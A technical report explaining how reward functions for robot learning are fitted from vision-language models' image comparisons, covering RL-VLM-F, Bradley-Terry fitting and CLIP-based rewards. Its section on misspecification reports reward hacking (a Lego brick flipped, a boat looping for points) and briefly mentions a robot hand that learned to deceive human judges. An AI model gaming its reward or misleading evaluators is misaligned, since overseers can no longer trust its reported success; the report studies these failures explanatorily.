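# Learning reward functions from the preference labels of vision-language models

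## Why learn a reward instead of writing one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase its total reward, a number it receives as it acts. People have usually written the rule for calculating reward by hand, as a formula over measured quantities such as distances and contacts. Since 2024, researchers have tried learning the reward function from the judgments of a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes both images and text, instead. They show the VLM two pictures of a robot at work, ask which is closer to a goal stated in words, and train a reward function on the model's answers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *RL-VLM-F* for seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth.

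### A robot arm and a drawer

One task in Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, is to open a drawer. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark in detail. The agent is whatever chooses the arm's movements, and the environment is everything those movements act on. At each time step, the environment is in some state (where the gripper, the handle and the drawer are), and the agent receives an observation, which may cover all or only part of that state. A camera image, for instance, leaves out whatever the gripper hides. In the version of the task used in *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the observation is a list of 39 numbers for the arm, the gripper, the objects, their recent history and the goal. The agent responds with an action of four numbers, three to move the gripper in space and one to open or close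 it. One attempt, called an episode, lasts 500 steps.

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks its next action from what it observes. The reward function gives it a number at each step. The return is the sum of those numbers over an episode, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, so a policy that opens the drawer early scores better than one that opens it late. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return, so anything the designer wants but leaves out of the reward will be learned only by luck.

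The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 whenever it is open past a set distance and 0 otherwise. Booth, Knox and colleagues observed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that such a sparse reward can match the true measure of success exactly and still be hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the arm at random and almost never pulls the handle, so it earns 0 in episode after episode and the algorithm has no differences in reward to learn from.

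Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into this with a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When the only reward was for a finished stack, the policy made no progress. With an added reward for grasping, it learned to grasp, but slowly. A further reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the policy still learned nothing beyond the grasp. The arm learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared the stack. Rewards for progress along the way are called dense or shaped rewards. Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid them by starting episodes partway along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks, but this requires having such a controller.

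### What goes into a hand-written reward

Chen and colleagues print the dense rewards that they use as a standard of comparison. Three of them, with the published weights filled in:

| Task | Reward at each step | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5 × caging + 5 × opening | How close the gripper is to the handle ("caging"); how far the handle has moved towards fully open ("opening") |
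| Soccer | The larger of two amounts: 3 if the gripper holds the ball plus 6.5 if the ball is in place; or 10 if the ball is within a set radius of the goal | Whether the gripper has hold of the ball; the distance from ball to goal |
| Pass Water | −10 × share of the water outside the glass − distance from glass to target | The number of water particles in and out of the glass; the position of the glass |

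Every weight in the table is a judgement. In Soccer, the two partial amounts add up to at most 9.5, so scoring always gives more reward than nearly scoring. In Pass Water, spilling 1% of the water lowers the reward as much as leaving the glass 0.1 units from the target. The benchmark counts the task as done when this reward exceeds −0.36, so a glass exactly on target can spill up to about 3.6% of its water and still succeed, although the task description asks for no spilling. In Drawer Open, the caging term is meant to bring the gripper to the handle, but it keeps giving reward if the gripper stays there and never pulls.

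A simulator can read all these quantities from memory, but a camera doesn't measure any of them directly. A separate vision system has to estimate distances from the pixels, the gripper may hide its own contact with the ball, and an ordinary camera can't count the water particles outside a glass. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same contrast between simulation, where rewards can be simple to program, and a real room without instruments, where the robot must get its reward from its own sensors.

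Laboratories have addressed this problem by adding sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) lists thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects and accelerometers to tell whether a door is open, and notes that each new task needs its own sensors. Although laboratories can put up with this inconvenience, it makes the method impractical in a stranger's kitchen.

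Writing a reward by hand is also laborious. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained a policy, looked at what it did, and changed the formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same practice in driving research. For all eight publications whose authors described their process, those authors had tuned the reward by hand until the policy looked satisfactory.

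Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts write rewards for a toy problem, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible fed, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy departed from the task. They tended to rate each situation on its own, while the algorithm adds rewards up over time. If being hungry but not thirsty gets at least as much reward as being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

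Changing the reward formula can also change which research results look good. Meta-World's first set of hand-written rewards was replaced, without documentation, by a second set on a different scale. McLean and colleagues ran the same algorithms with both sets. On a group of ten tasks, one algorithm, PaCo, had a success rate of 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones.

A language model can write the reward program instead of a person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that do this and reports that their programs typically far surpass those written by people. This removes much of the labour, but the program still depends on measurements of the task. Wang and colleagues object that such methods usually assume access to the simulator's code and its exact internal state. Some objects, such as a folded cloth, also can't be described by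 a short list of coordinates that would fit in a formula.

### Misspecification and reward hacking

A reward function is misspecified when what it rewards differs from what its designer wants. The designer may have left out a condition, set a weight badly, or rewarded something that usually accompanies success but can occur without it.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits a mismatch between the reward and the intended task to gain reward without doing the task. A policy can do this without planning to, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, and exploiting a loophole often earns reward sooner than doing the task.

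In one of the best-known cases, from the Lego experiment, the designers wanted to reward lifting the red brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward at one stage depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Tipping the brick upside down where it lay also raised that face and was much easier than picking it up, so the arm flipped it. Popov and colleagues report a second failure from the same project, in which the arm held on to the first brick and did not stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The second failure came from the same adding-up mistake as in the grid world, although the designers were specialists who knew the task well.

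A written reward can also fail without a coding error. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game. The boat circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that this gets worse with better algorithms, because a strong learner finds intricate loopholes that a weak one would miss. Recent evidence suggests at least that benchmark designers have not closed these loopholes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. Two movements that the researchers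 scripted, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, earned about as much, which is evidence of loopholes that doesn't depend on the ratings. These loopholes matter for the rest of this report because studies of learned rewards treat hand-written rewards of this kind as the ground truth against which they measure success.

### Learning the reward from human comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor put into a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on that fact. It runs three processes at the same time:

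1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more reward. The reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that starts out knowing nothing about the task.
2. The system takes pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the system drops the pair.
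3. The system refits the reward model so that the clips people prefer get the higher total reward. It does this through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one item is preferred.

Each choice is a preference label, and the method is called preference-based reinforcement learning. With 700 human labels per task, Christiano and colleagues came close to the results of ordinary training on the benchmark's own reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were weaker on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels per game. The policy matched or beat ordinary training in some games but never got past the first level in Qbert. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the comparisons are rough.

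The more persuasive result comes from a task that has no benchmark reward to compare against and for which a reward formula would be hard to write. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 labels, which took less than an hour to give.

Labeling has to continue while the policy learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, the policy moved on to situations the labels didn't cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that went on indefinitely. A learned reward can therefore still be misspecified. In the same line of work, a simulated robot hand learned behavior that deceived the people judging it.

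A reward learned from judgments of video clips can reflect only what the clips show, whether a person or a model judges them. The benchmark's rewards for the robotics tasks deduct points for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Because torque is not visible in a clip, Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from the benchmark before making their comparison.

### Replacing the person with a model

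Although the human labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, they cost more than the computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 labels took five hours of labour, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing for the same run cost about $25. These sums are small for one Atari game, but every new task needs new labels. A single comparison also carries little information, so, as Wang and colleagues stress, a reward model needs many of them before it can train a policy. This makes AI feedback appealing, because it uses judgements from an AI model where human judgements would otherwise train the system.

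Two kinds of vision-language model could do this job. Contrastive models, such as CLIP, only measure how well an image and a text match. CLIP turns each into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists can serve directly as a reward, without asking the model to compare images or answer a question. For example, the reward is higher when the camera image more closely matches "The drawer is opened". Both Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues describe these scores as noisy and sensitive to the wording of the goal, and researchers have often had to retrain the model on images from the task before it was very useful.

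Generative models such as Gemini, GPT-4V and Qwen-VL take images and text as input and produce text. They can therefore make the comparisons that Christiano and colleagues asked people to make, with two still images instead of two clips and a phrase such as "maximise drawer opening" for the goal. They can also indicate that they find no difference. Wang and colleagues treat this response as an abstention and leave the pair out of the reward model's training, as Christiano and colleagues did when a person declined to compare two clips.

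## How do a model's image comparisons become a reward function?

RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024) uses the same loop as Christiano et al. but replaces the human labellers with a VLM. For each new task, a person writes one phrase describing the goal. Its code extends the algorithm for human labels introduced in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021).

### The training loop

The system keeps a replay buffer, which records every step the agent takes (the state, the action, the next state and the reward), along with a store of camera images and a store of preference labels. The policy and the reward model both start with random weights. Training then repeats these steps:

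1. The policy acts in the simulator. Each step goes into the replay buffer with the reward that the current reward model gives it, and a picture of the scene goes into the image store.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm draws random batches from the replay buffer and updates the policy.
3. Every few thousand steps, the system draws pairs of pictures at random from the image store.
4. The VLM compares each pair in words, and then turns its own comparison into a label.
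5. The system drops the pairs on which the VLM abstained and trains the reward model on the rest, together with the labels from earlier rounds.
6. The updated reward model recalculates the reward of every step in the replay buffer, and the policy goes back to acting.

The image store mixes pictures from early in training with recent ones, so a pair can contain one of each. The simplest way to choose pairs is at random. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but this made the results worse on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs helped with a simulated four-legged robot but made no difference on easier walking and running tasks. Wang and colleagues leave better ways to choose pairs to future work.

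Each item in a pair is a single still image. Chen and colleagues also use stills, explaining that VLMs remain less reliable with video or with many images in complex scenes. However, Christiano and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both found that reward models learned more from a label on a clip than from a label on a single moment. A still of a ball in front of a goal doesn't show whether the ball is rolling in or out. The method therefore suits tasks in which one picture is enough to tell how well the task is going.

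The appendix to RL-VLM-F gives the labelling schedule for each task:

| Task | Pairs per round | Steps between rounds | Maximum number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| CartPole | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Straighten Rope, Pass Water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Fold Cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

For the drawer, this comes to one pair for every 100 steps, so the full budget would last for two million steps. That budget of 20,000 pairs is nearly 30 times the number of labels Christiano and colleagues used for each robotics task. Their contractors took three to five seconds per label, and at that speed a person would need 17 to 28 hours to label that many pairs for one task. The number of labels makes up for the information each one lacks, although the VLM abstains on some queries, and those count toward the budget too.

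### The two prompts

Wang and colleagues query the VLM twice about each pair of images. The analysis prompt contains both images and three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal. The VLM answers in free text.

The labelling prompt contains no images. It repeats the three questions, adds the VLM's answers, and asks in which image the goal is better achieved. The VLM must reply with 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 "if the text is unsure or there is no difference." Wang and colleagues point out that a language model without vision could do this step, since it only involves reading. Details that the description omits therefore can't affect the label. If the VLM writes that both drawers are slightly open, the labelling step has no basis for choosing between them, even if one is open twice as far as the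 other.

A person can read the written analysis afterwards and check whether the label follows from it. Wang and colleagues also tested whether asking for the label in a separate step improves the policy. They ran four tasks (Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into and Straighten Rope) with a single prompt that had the same three questions but asked for the label straight away. The resulting policies did worse on three of the four. The benefit of the separate step may depend on how good the VLM is, since Chen and colleagues found that a single short prompt was often good enough for the newer Gemini 2.0.

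Both prompts use the same wording for every task except for the goal, and Wang and colleagues list the goal phrases they used. Some describe an outcome, such as "to open the drawer" or "to move the soccer ball into the goal". The phrase for Sweep Into, in which the arm has to push a cube into a hole in the table, describes a quantity, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". With a quantity, the VLM can rank two pictures that both fall short of success, as nearly all pictures do early in training. Chen and colleagues later reworded the drawer and soccer goals in the same way.

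In Pass Water, the goal is to bring the container as close as possible to a red circle "without causing too many water droplets to spill". The hand-written reward for this task explicitly weights spilled water against distance. When the reward is learned from a VLM's preferences, the designer doesn't have to choose this weight but also doesn't know its value, because it depends on how the VLM interprets "too many", which may vary between image pairs.

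### Fitting rewards to labels

The reward model is a neural network that takes one image and outputs one number. Nobody tells it what the number should be for any image. It has only the labels, and the Bradley-Terry model connects the two. For images A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that the labeller prefers B is

P(B preferred) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(B)) shows that only the difference between the rewards matters:

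P(B preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))]

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as B's reward increases relative to the other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose image A shows a nearly closed drawer, image B shows a half-open one, and the reward model currently gives them rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. The difference is 0.6, so the predicted probability that the VLM prefers B is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.646.

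Training compares this prediction with the actual label through the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that came back:

loss = −ln P(the image that the VLM chose)

If the VLM chose B, the loss is −ln 0.646 = 0.44. If it chose A, the loss is −ln 0.354 = 1.04. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all labelled pairs, and the slope of the loss shows which way each label pushes the two rewards:

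| Label | Loss | Push on r(A), now 0.2 | Push on r(B), now 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better | 0.44 | down, strength 0.35 | up, strength 0.35 |
| A is better | 1.04 | up, strength 0.65 | down, strength 0.65 |
| Equally good (human labels only) | 0.74 | up, strength 0.15 | down, strength 0.15 |

Each label pushes the rewards of the two images in opposite directions with equal strength. A label that agrees with the reward model pushes the rewards further apart, while one that contradicts it pushes them together, almost twice as strongly in this example. The strength is the probability the reward model gave to the other answer, so a label it already predicts with confidence changes very little.

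The last row of the table applies only to the human version. When a person judged two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues kept the pair and split the label equally between them, which trains the reward model to give the clips similar rewards. RL-VLM-F discards pairs that the vision-language model labels as equally good or unsure, so its reward model is never trained directly to give two images the same reward.

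Each label changes weights that the network uses for every image, so a label on two pictures of drawers also changes the rewards for pictures of similar-looking drawers. This is how a few thousand comparisons can produce a reward for pictures that the VLM never compared.

The size of a reward difference reflects how consistently the VLM prefers one picture to the other. Suppose the VLM compares many pairs like A and B and picks the more open drawer 75% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 75%, which happens when the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the VLM were right every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so no finite gap would minimize it. Unlike the corresponding term in the hand-written reward, the gap doesn't measure how much further the drawer has moved. Two clearly different pictures can therefore get very different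 rewards even when little progress on the task separates them.

RL-VLM-F limits the gap by passing the output through tanh, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Two rewards can then differ by at most 2, so the predicted probability can't exceed 0.88 and the loss from one wrong label can't exceed 2.13. Christiano and colleagues got a similar effect by assuming that 10% of the answers were random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. PEBBLE and RL-VLM-F also both train three reward models from different starting weights, so that the reward doesn't depend on a single network.

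This way of fitting the reward is still in use. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its labelling method and Bradley-Terry model from RL-VLM-F, though it notes that a loss based on the absolute error suits unreliable labels better. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) instead trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences. Training a reward model adds an extra stage, but the trained model is a small network fast enough to score an image at every step, while the VLM processes only about one query per hundred steps.

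### Recalculating old rewards

The policy in RL-VLM-F learns through soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can reuse old experience. Alongside the policy it trains a critic, a network that estimates how much return will follow from taking a given action in a given state. The critic learns from steps in the replay buffer, and for each one it aims at this target:

target = stored reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

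(The full version adds a bonus for varied actions.) An old step is as good for this purpose as a new one if its reward is still correct, which is always true of a hand-written reward. A learned reward goes out of date as soon as the reward model changes.

Suppose the arm nudged the drawer open in the first few thousand steps, and the untrained reward model happened to score that image −0.3. After a dozen rounds of labels, the reward model scores the same image 0.5. If the buffer still holds −0.3, the critic will learn from an outdated score that nudging the drawer is bad. Because the buffer contains steps scored by many versions of the reward model, the critic would be fitting a mixture of contradictory rewards.

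Christiano and colleagues avoided this by using algorithms that learn mainly from fresh experience, but these need many more steps in the environment. *PEBBLE* instead runs the new reward model over the entire buffer after every update and overwrites the old rewards. Lee and colleagues tested this relabelling on the four-legged robot with 1,400 labels, in ten runs with it and ten without, and it improved the robot's walking considerably. The labels in that test contained no mistakes, because a program generated them from the benchmark's reward. RL-VLM-F overwrites its stored rewards in the same way, though its labels are noisier. This requires no new VLM queries, because only the reward model has to process the stored images again.

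A policy with random weights mostly twitches on the spot, so its images look alike and are hard to rank. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues therefore begin with a period in which the policy is rewarded only for reaching states unlike those already in the buffer, which gives the labeller more varied images to compare in the first round. Wang and colleagues say their method builds on *PEBBLE*, including this period, but their pseudocode starts directly from a random policy.

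### Results on seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. One was CartPole, a classic task of keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Open Drawer, Soccer and Sweep Into came from Meta-World, and Fold Cloth, Straighten Rope and Pass Water came from SoftGym, a set of simulated tasks with cloth, rope and liquids. The team repeated each experiment with five random seeds and used Gemini-Pro as the VLM for every task except Fold Cloth.

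The RL-VLM-F paper compares its method with other ways of getting a reward from the same goal and images. One used CLIP's similarity score as the reward, and another used the score from BLIP-2, a similar model. RoboCLIP, tested only on the Meta-World tasks, matches a video of the whole attempt against the text. The last had the VLM score each image instead of comparing two. All the policies learned with the same algorithm and settings, so differences in the results come from the reward.

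RL-VLM-F did better than all of these methods on every task. Policies trained on the CLIP and BLIP-2 rewards solved only CartPole. In Pass Water, the policies trained on the alternative rewards either left the glass where it was or spilled a lot of water on the way, while the RL-VLM-F policy delivered the glass without spilling. In Straighten Rope, only RL-VLM-F among these methods fully straightened the rope.

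A more demanding comparison replaces the VLM with a program that, for each pair, picks the state that the benchmark's hand-written reward rates higher. The rest of the method is unchanged, so the comparison isolates the harm done by the VLM's mistakes. RL-VLM-F matched or exceeded this version on six of the seven tasks, although one would expect labels from the hand-written reward to set an upper limit.

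This is a strong result for the labels, but it doesn't show that nearly all of them were correct. A reward model can average out many mistakes, and if both versions solve a task completely, comparing them can't show which had the better labels. Wang and colleagues also trained policies directly on the hand-written reward, without labels, and RL-VLM-F reached about the same final performance on most tasks.

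The exception was Fold Cloth, where the policy has to fold a cloth diagonally from one corner to the opposite one. RL-VLM-F came closer to a proper fold than the other learned rewards, but not as close as the version with ground-truth labels. Gemini-Pro did poorly on this task, so Wang and colleagues switched to GPT-4V, which did much better but had a usage quota. The quota limited this task to 500 pairs, a fortieth of the number for the drawer. Wrong labels do more harm when there are fewer correct ones to outweigh them, so it's hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the cloth and how much to the quota.

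The switch also relied on knowledge that a real user wouldn't have. SoftGym measures how well the cloth is folded, so Wang and colleagues could see that Gemini-Pro was failing. Someone with a new task and no such measure would have to notice the problem by watching the policy.

A learned reward can be noisy and still train a good policy. Wang and colleagues took expert runs of the three Meta-World tasks, in which the arm completes the task, and plotted the learned reward at each step. The reward dipped often, when it should have risen steadily. In Open Drawer and Soccer, it was at least highest where the task was most complete. This wasn't true in Sweep Into, even though that was the task on which RL-VLM-F did best against the ground-truth labels.

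### Why Sweep Into beat the ground-truth labels

Wang and colleagues suspect the explanation is that the benchmark's own reward for Sweep Into is slightly wrong. It rewards grasping the cube, although the arm can push the cube into the hole without grasping it.

Chen and colleagues print a reward formula that takes the larger of two amounts. The first adds 2 if the gripper holds the cube and 6 if the cube is in place. The second is 10 if the cube is within a set radius of the hole. If the gripper holds the cube far from the hole in one picture, and the cube lies free just outside the radius in another, the formula as printed gives 2 to the first picture and 0 to the second. A label made from it therefore ranks the first picture higher, even though the cube is farther from the hole. A VLM that has to judge the distance between the cube and the hole should choose the second picture, which is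 what the task needs.

The result may have another cause, which would make it less flattering to the VLM. Wang and colleagues removed the robot from the Meta-World images for all methods except RoboCLIP. Their description implies that this included the reward model trained on ground-truth labels. If so, some of that model's labels depended on a grasp that its images didn't show, and those labels would act like random errors in training. The VLM's labels can't have this problem, because they come from the same images that the reward model uses. Repeating the experiment without the grasping term in the formula would show whether that term is responsible, and repeating it with the robot visible would show whether the missing arm is.

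In either case, the result was visible only because Meta-World has a test of success separate from its reward. For CartPole and the SoftGym tasks, Wang and colleagues measured performance by the benchmark's total reward. If a policy were trained on better judgements than the benchmark's own, the score on those tasks would not reflect the improvement, because the same formula provides both the ground-truth labels and the score.

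### What made the tasks easier

RL-VLM-F needs only images and a phrase to produce a reward, but the policies in these experiments received the simulator's internal state instead of images. In the Meta-World tasks, this state is the list of 39 numbers from the drawer example. In Straighten Rope, it is the position of every particle of the rope, and in Pass Water, it includes the amount of water inside and outside the glass. The policies therefore still needed exact measurements. A robot in a real kitchen would need a policy that works from camera images, which is harder to train.

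Many of the tasks also began partly done. In Fold Cloth, the gripper already held the corner of the cloth, and the policy only had to choose where on the table to put it down. In Straighten Rope, two grippers already held the ends. The glass in Pass Water could move only along a straight line. In the Meta-World tasks, the gripper started close to the object, and Wang and colleagues moved the camera to put the object near the centre of the picture. Chen and colleagues kept this starting position and camera in their own Meta-World experiments two years later.

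The most unusual change was making the robot transparent in the Meta-World images, so that the VLM's comparisons would depend more on the object. This can be done by changing the simulator's settings, but for real camera images someone would have to erase the arm from every frame and fill in the background. Wang and colleagues say existing inpainting techniques can do this.

If the arm is removed from the images, the learned reward can't encourage the gripper to approach the object. While the gripper moves towards the drawer handle, the drawer stays shut and every image without the robot looks the same. The VLM has no basis for preferring one to another, so the reward model has to give them all the same reward. The benchmark's formula, by contrast, devotes half of its weight to bringing the gripper to the handle. The learned reward is flat until the object moves, just as a sparse reward is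 flat until the task is done. Starting the gripper next to the handle probably makes up for this, because random movements from there will soon move the drawer and produce two images that differ.

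## Why ask for comparisons rather than scores?

Training a policy requires a numerical reward at every step, and asking a model which of two pictures is better is an indirect way to get one. A pretrained model can also score a single picture, give it a rating such as "good" or "bad", or write a program that calculates the reward. Researchers had tried several of these methods before RL-VLM-F, and some worked.

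### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

The shortest route uses CLIP, the contrastive model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the cosine of the angle between two such lists as the reward:

reward = (t · s) / (‖t‖ × ‖s‖)

Here t is the list for the goal text and s is the list for the current picture. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖t‖ is the length of t as a vector. The reward is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This method, called VLM-RM, doesn't require labels or training a reward model.

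Much of the similarity has nothing to do with the goal, however. A picture of a standing robot matches "a humanoid robot kneeling" fairly well, simply because it shows a humanoid robot. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added an optional correction, which uses a second text for the neutral situation, such as "a humanoid robot". Scale all the lists to length 1 and call them g for the goal, b for the baseline and s for the picture. Draw a line through b and g, and let p be the point on it closest to s. The corrected reward is

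reward = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

With α = 0, this is the plain cosine again. With α = 1, only the picture's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. That line may miss something that matters for kneeling, so α is a setting to tune. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

In the main test, a simulated humanoid had to take up eight poses, each described in one sentence. Policies trained with the plain cosine succeeded in 100% of attempts at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. They managed hands on hips in 64% of attempts, and never managed crossed arms or standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make it impossible to balance on one leg. The percentages are rough,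 because a single author judged the attempts and counted as a success any in which the robot held the pose for at least half the time. Even so, the robot learned the lotus position, for which a reward formula would be hard to write by hand.

The result depended heavily on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in only 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The result also depended on the size of the model. Across four CLIP models, the rewards' agreement with human labels improved gradually with size, but the success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest.

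Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, a study from Google DeepMind, also found that larger CLIP models gave better rewards and better policies. They turned the similarity into a yes-or-no test of success. For each picture, they calculated its similarity to the goal text and to the texts of other goals in the same environment, and then the goal's share of the total:

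p = exp(similarity to the goal / τ) / sum of exp(similarity / τ) over all the texts

The reward is 1 if p exceeds a set threshold and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first 1. The temperature τ controls how much a small lead in similarity counts. Suppose a phone's screen has a similarity of 0.30 to the text for Gmail and 0.25 to the text for each of nine other apps. With τ = 0.01, Gmail's share is about 94%. This method also relies on comparison, but of several sentences for one picture, whereas RL-VLM-F compares two pictures for one sentence.

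Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated home and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. The agents received only the CLIP reward, but the true reward from the environments also rose. It stayed below the CLIP reward, which the researchers attribute to CLIP's mistakes. However, they measured the true reward on goals held out from training, which could also have lowered it. The true reward never fell during training while the CLIP reward kept rising, but it might have in a longer run.

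These successes are hard to reconcile with RL-VLM-F's results, in which CLIP's similarity solved only CartPole. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. CLIP learned from internet captions, which often mention that someone is kneeling or that a screenshot shows Gmail, but hardly ever that a drawer is open three centimetres further than before. Its training therefore rarely required it to represent small steps of progress.

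### A score from 0 to 1

Comparisons beat scores on all seven of Wang and colleagues' tasks. To get the scores, they used a simpler prompt that asked the same VLM to describe one image and rate it from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the goal was achieved. They then trained a reward model by minimising the squared difference between its output and the VLM's score. The number and timing of queries and the network design were the same as for comparisons.

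In Open Drawer, Wang and colleagues ran the reward model trained on scores on an expert's attempt, in which the drawer goes from shut to open, and its output stayed at zero throughout. They think this is because most of the scores in training were 0. Suppose the VLM gives 98 of 100 images a 0 and the other two a 1. A network that outputs 0 for everything has an average squared error of only 0.02, so training does little to make it pick out the two exceptions. The policy then receives a reward of 0 whatever it does, so its training doesn't favor opening the drawer, and the next batch of images will mostly score 0 as well.

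A reward model trained on comparisons can't achieve a low loss this way. If it gives every image the same reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability of one half for each pair, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, on every labelled pair, however rare open drawers are. The loss can fall only if the model starts to rank the images. Pairs of equally shut drawers don't dominate the data either, provided the VLM abstains on them. And when one drawer is shut and the other slightly open, a comparison can distinguish them even if both would score 0.

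Scores also have to mean the same thing from one query to the next. A VLM might give 0.3 to a narrow gap in one answer and 0.2 to a wider one in another, and the reward model would then be trained on contradictory scores. In a comparison, the VLM sees both pictures in the same query, so it applies the same reading of the goal to both, whether generous or strict.

The test wasn't quite fair, though. Each comparison query contains two pictures and each scoring query only one, so the same number of queries covered twice as many pictures for RL-VLM-F. The scoring prompt defined 1 but not 0.3 or 0.7. The goal phrase for Sweep Into names a distance to minimise, so it doesn't describe a state that clearly deserves a 1. The experiment is good evidence against this way of scoring with the VLMs of early 2024, but weaker evidence against scores in general.

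### What comparisons leave out

A choice between two pictures carries at most one bit of information. There are so many possible orders for 100 pictures that sorting them takes at least 525 choices in the worst case, while 100 accurate scores would be enough. A reward model doesn't need a perfect order, since it generalises between similar pictures, but the limited information in each choice helps explain why RL-VLM-F's query budgets are in the thousands.

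The label also doesn't record how much better the chosen picture is, and no number of labels can determine which reward value means the task is done. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves its predictions unchanged. This does no harm in Meta-World, because every episode lasts 500 steps and the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return.

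Whether rewards are positive or negative matters when an episode can end early. If rewards are positive and the episode stops at success, a policy may earn more by staying just short of the goal. If rewards are negative, it may earn more by ending the episode sooner, even by failing. Rocamonde and colleagues faced a version of this problem in CartPole, where an episode normally ends when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward would teach the policy to keep the pole up, even a reward that ignored the image, so they removed the early ending to make sure they were testing CLIP.

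When the end point is easy to see, such as an app being open, a success test like DeepMind's is simpler. The robot can also use it to decide when to stop, which it can't do with a comparison. But the agent must sometimes reach the goal by chance, or it will have nothing to learn from, and false positives must be rare, because a policy can learn to seek them out.

### Ratings on a few levels

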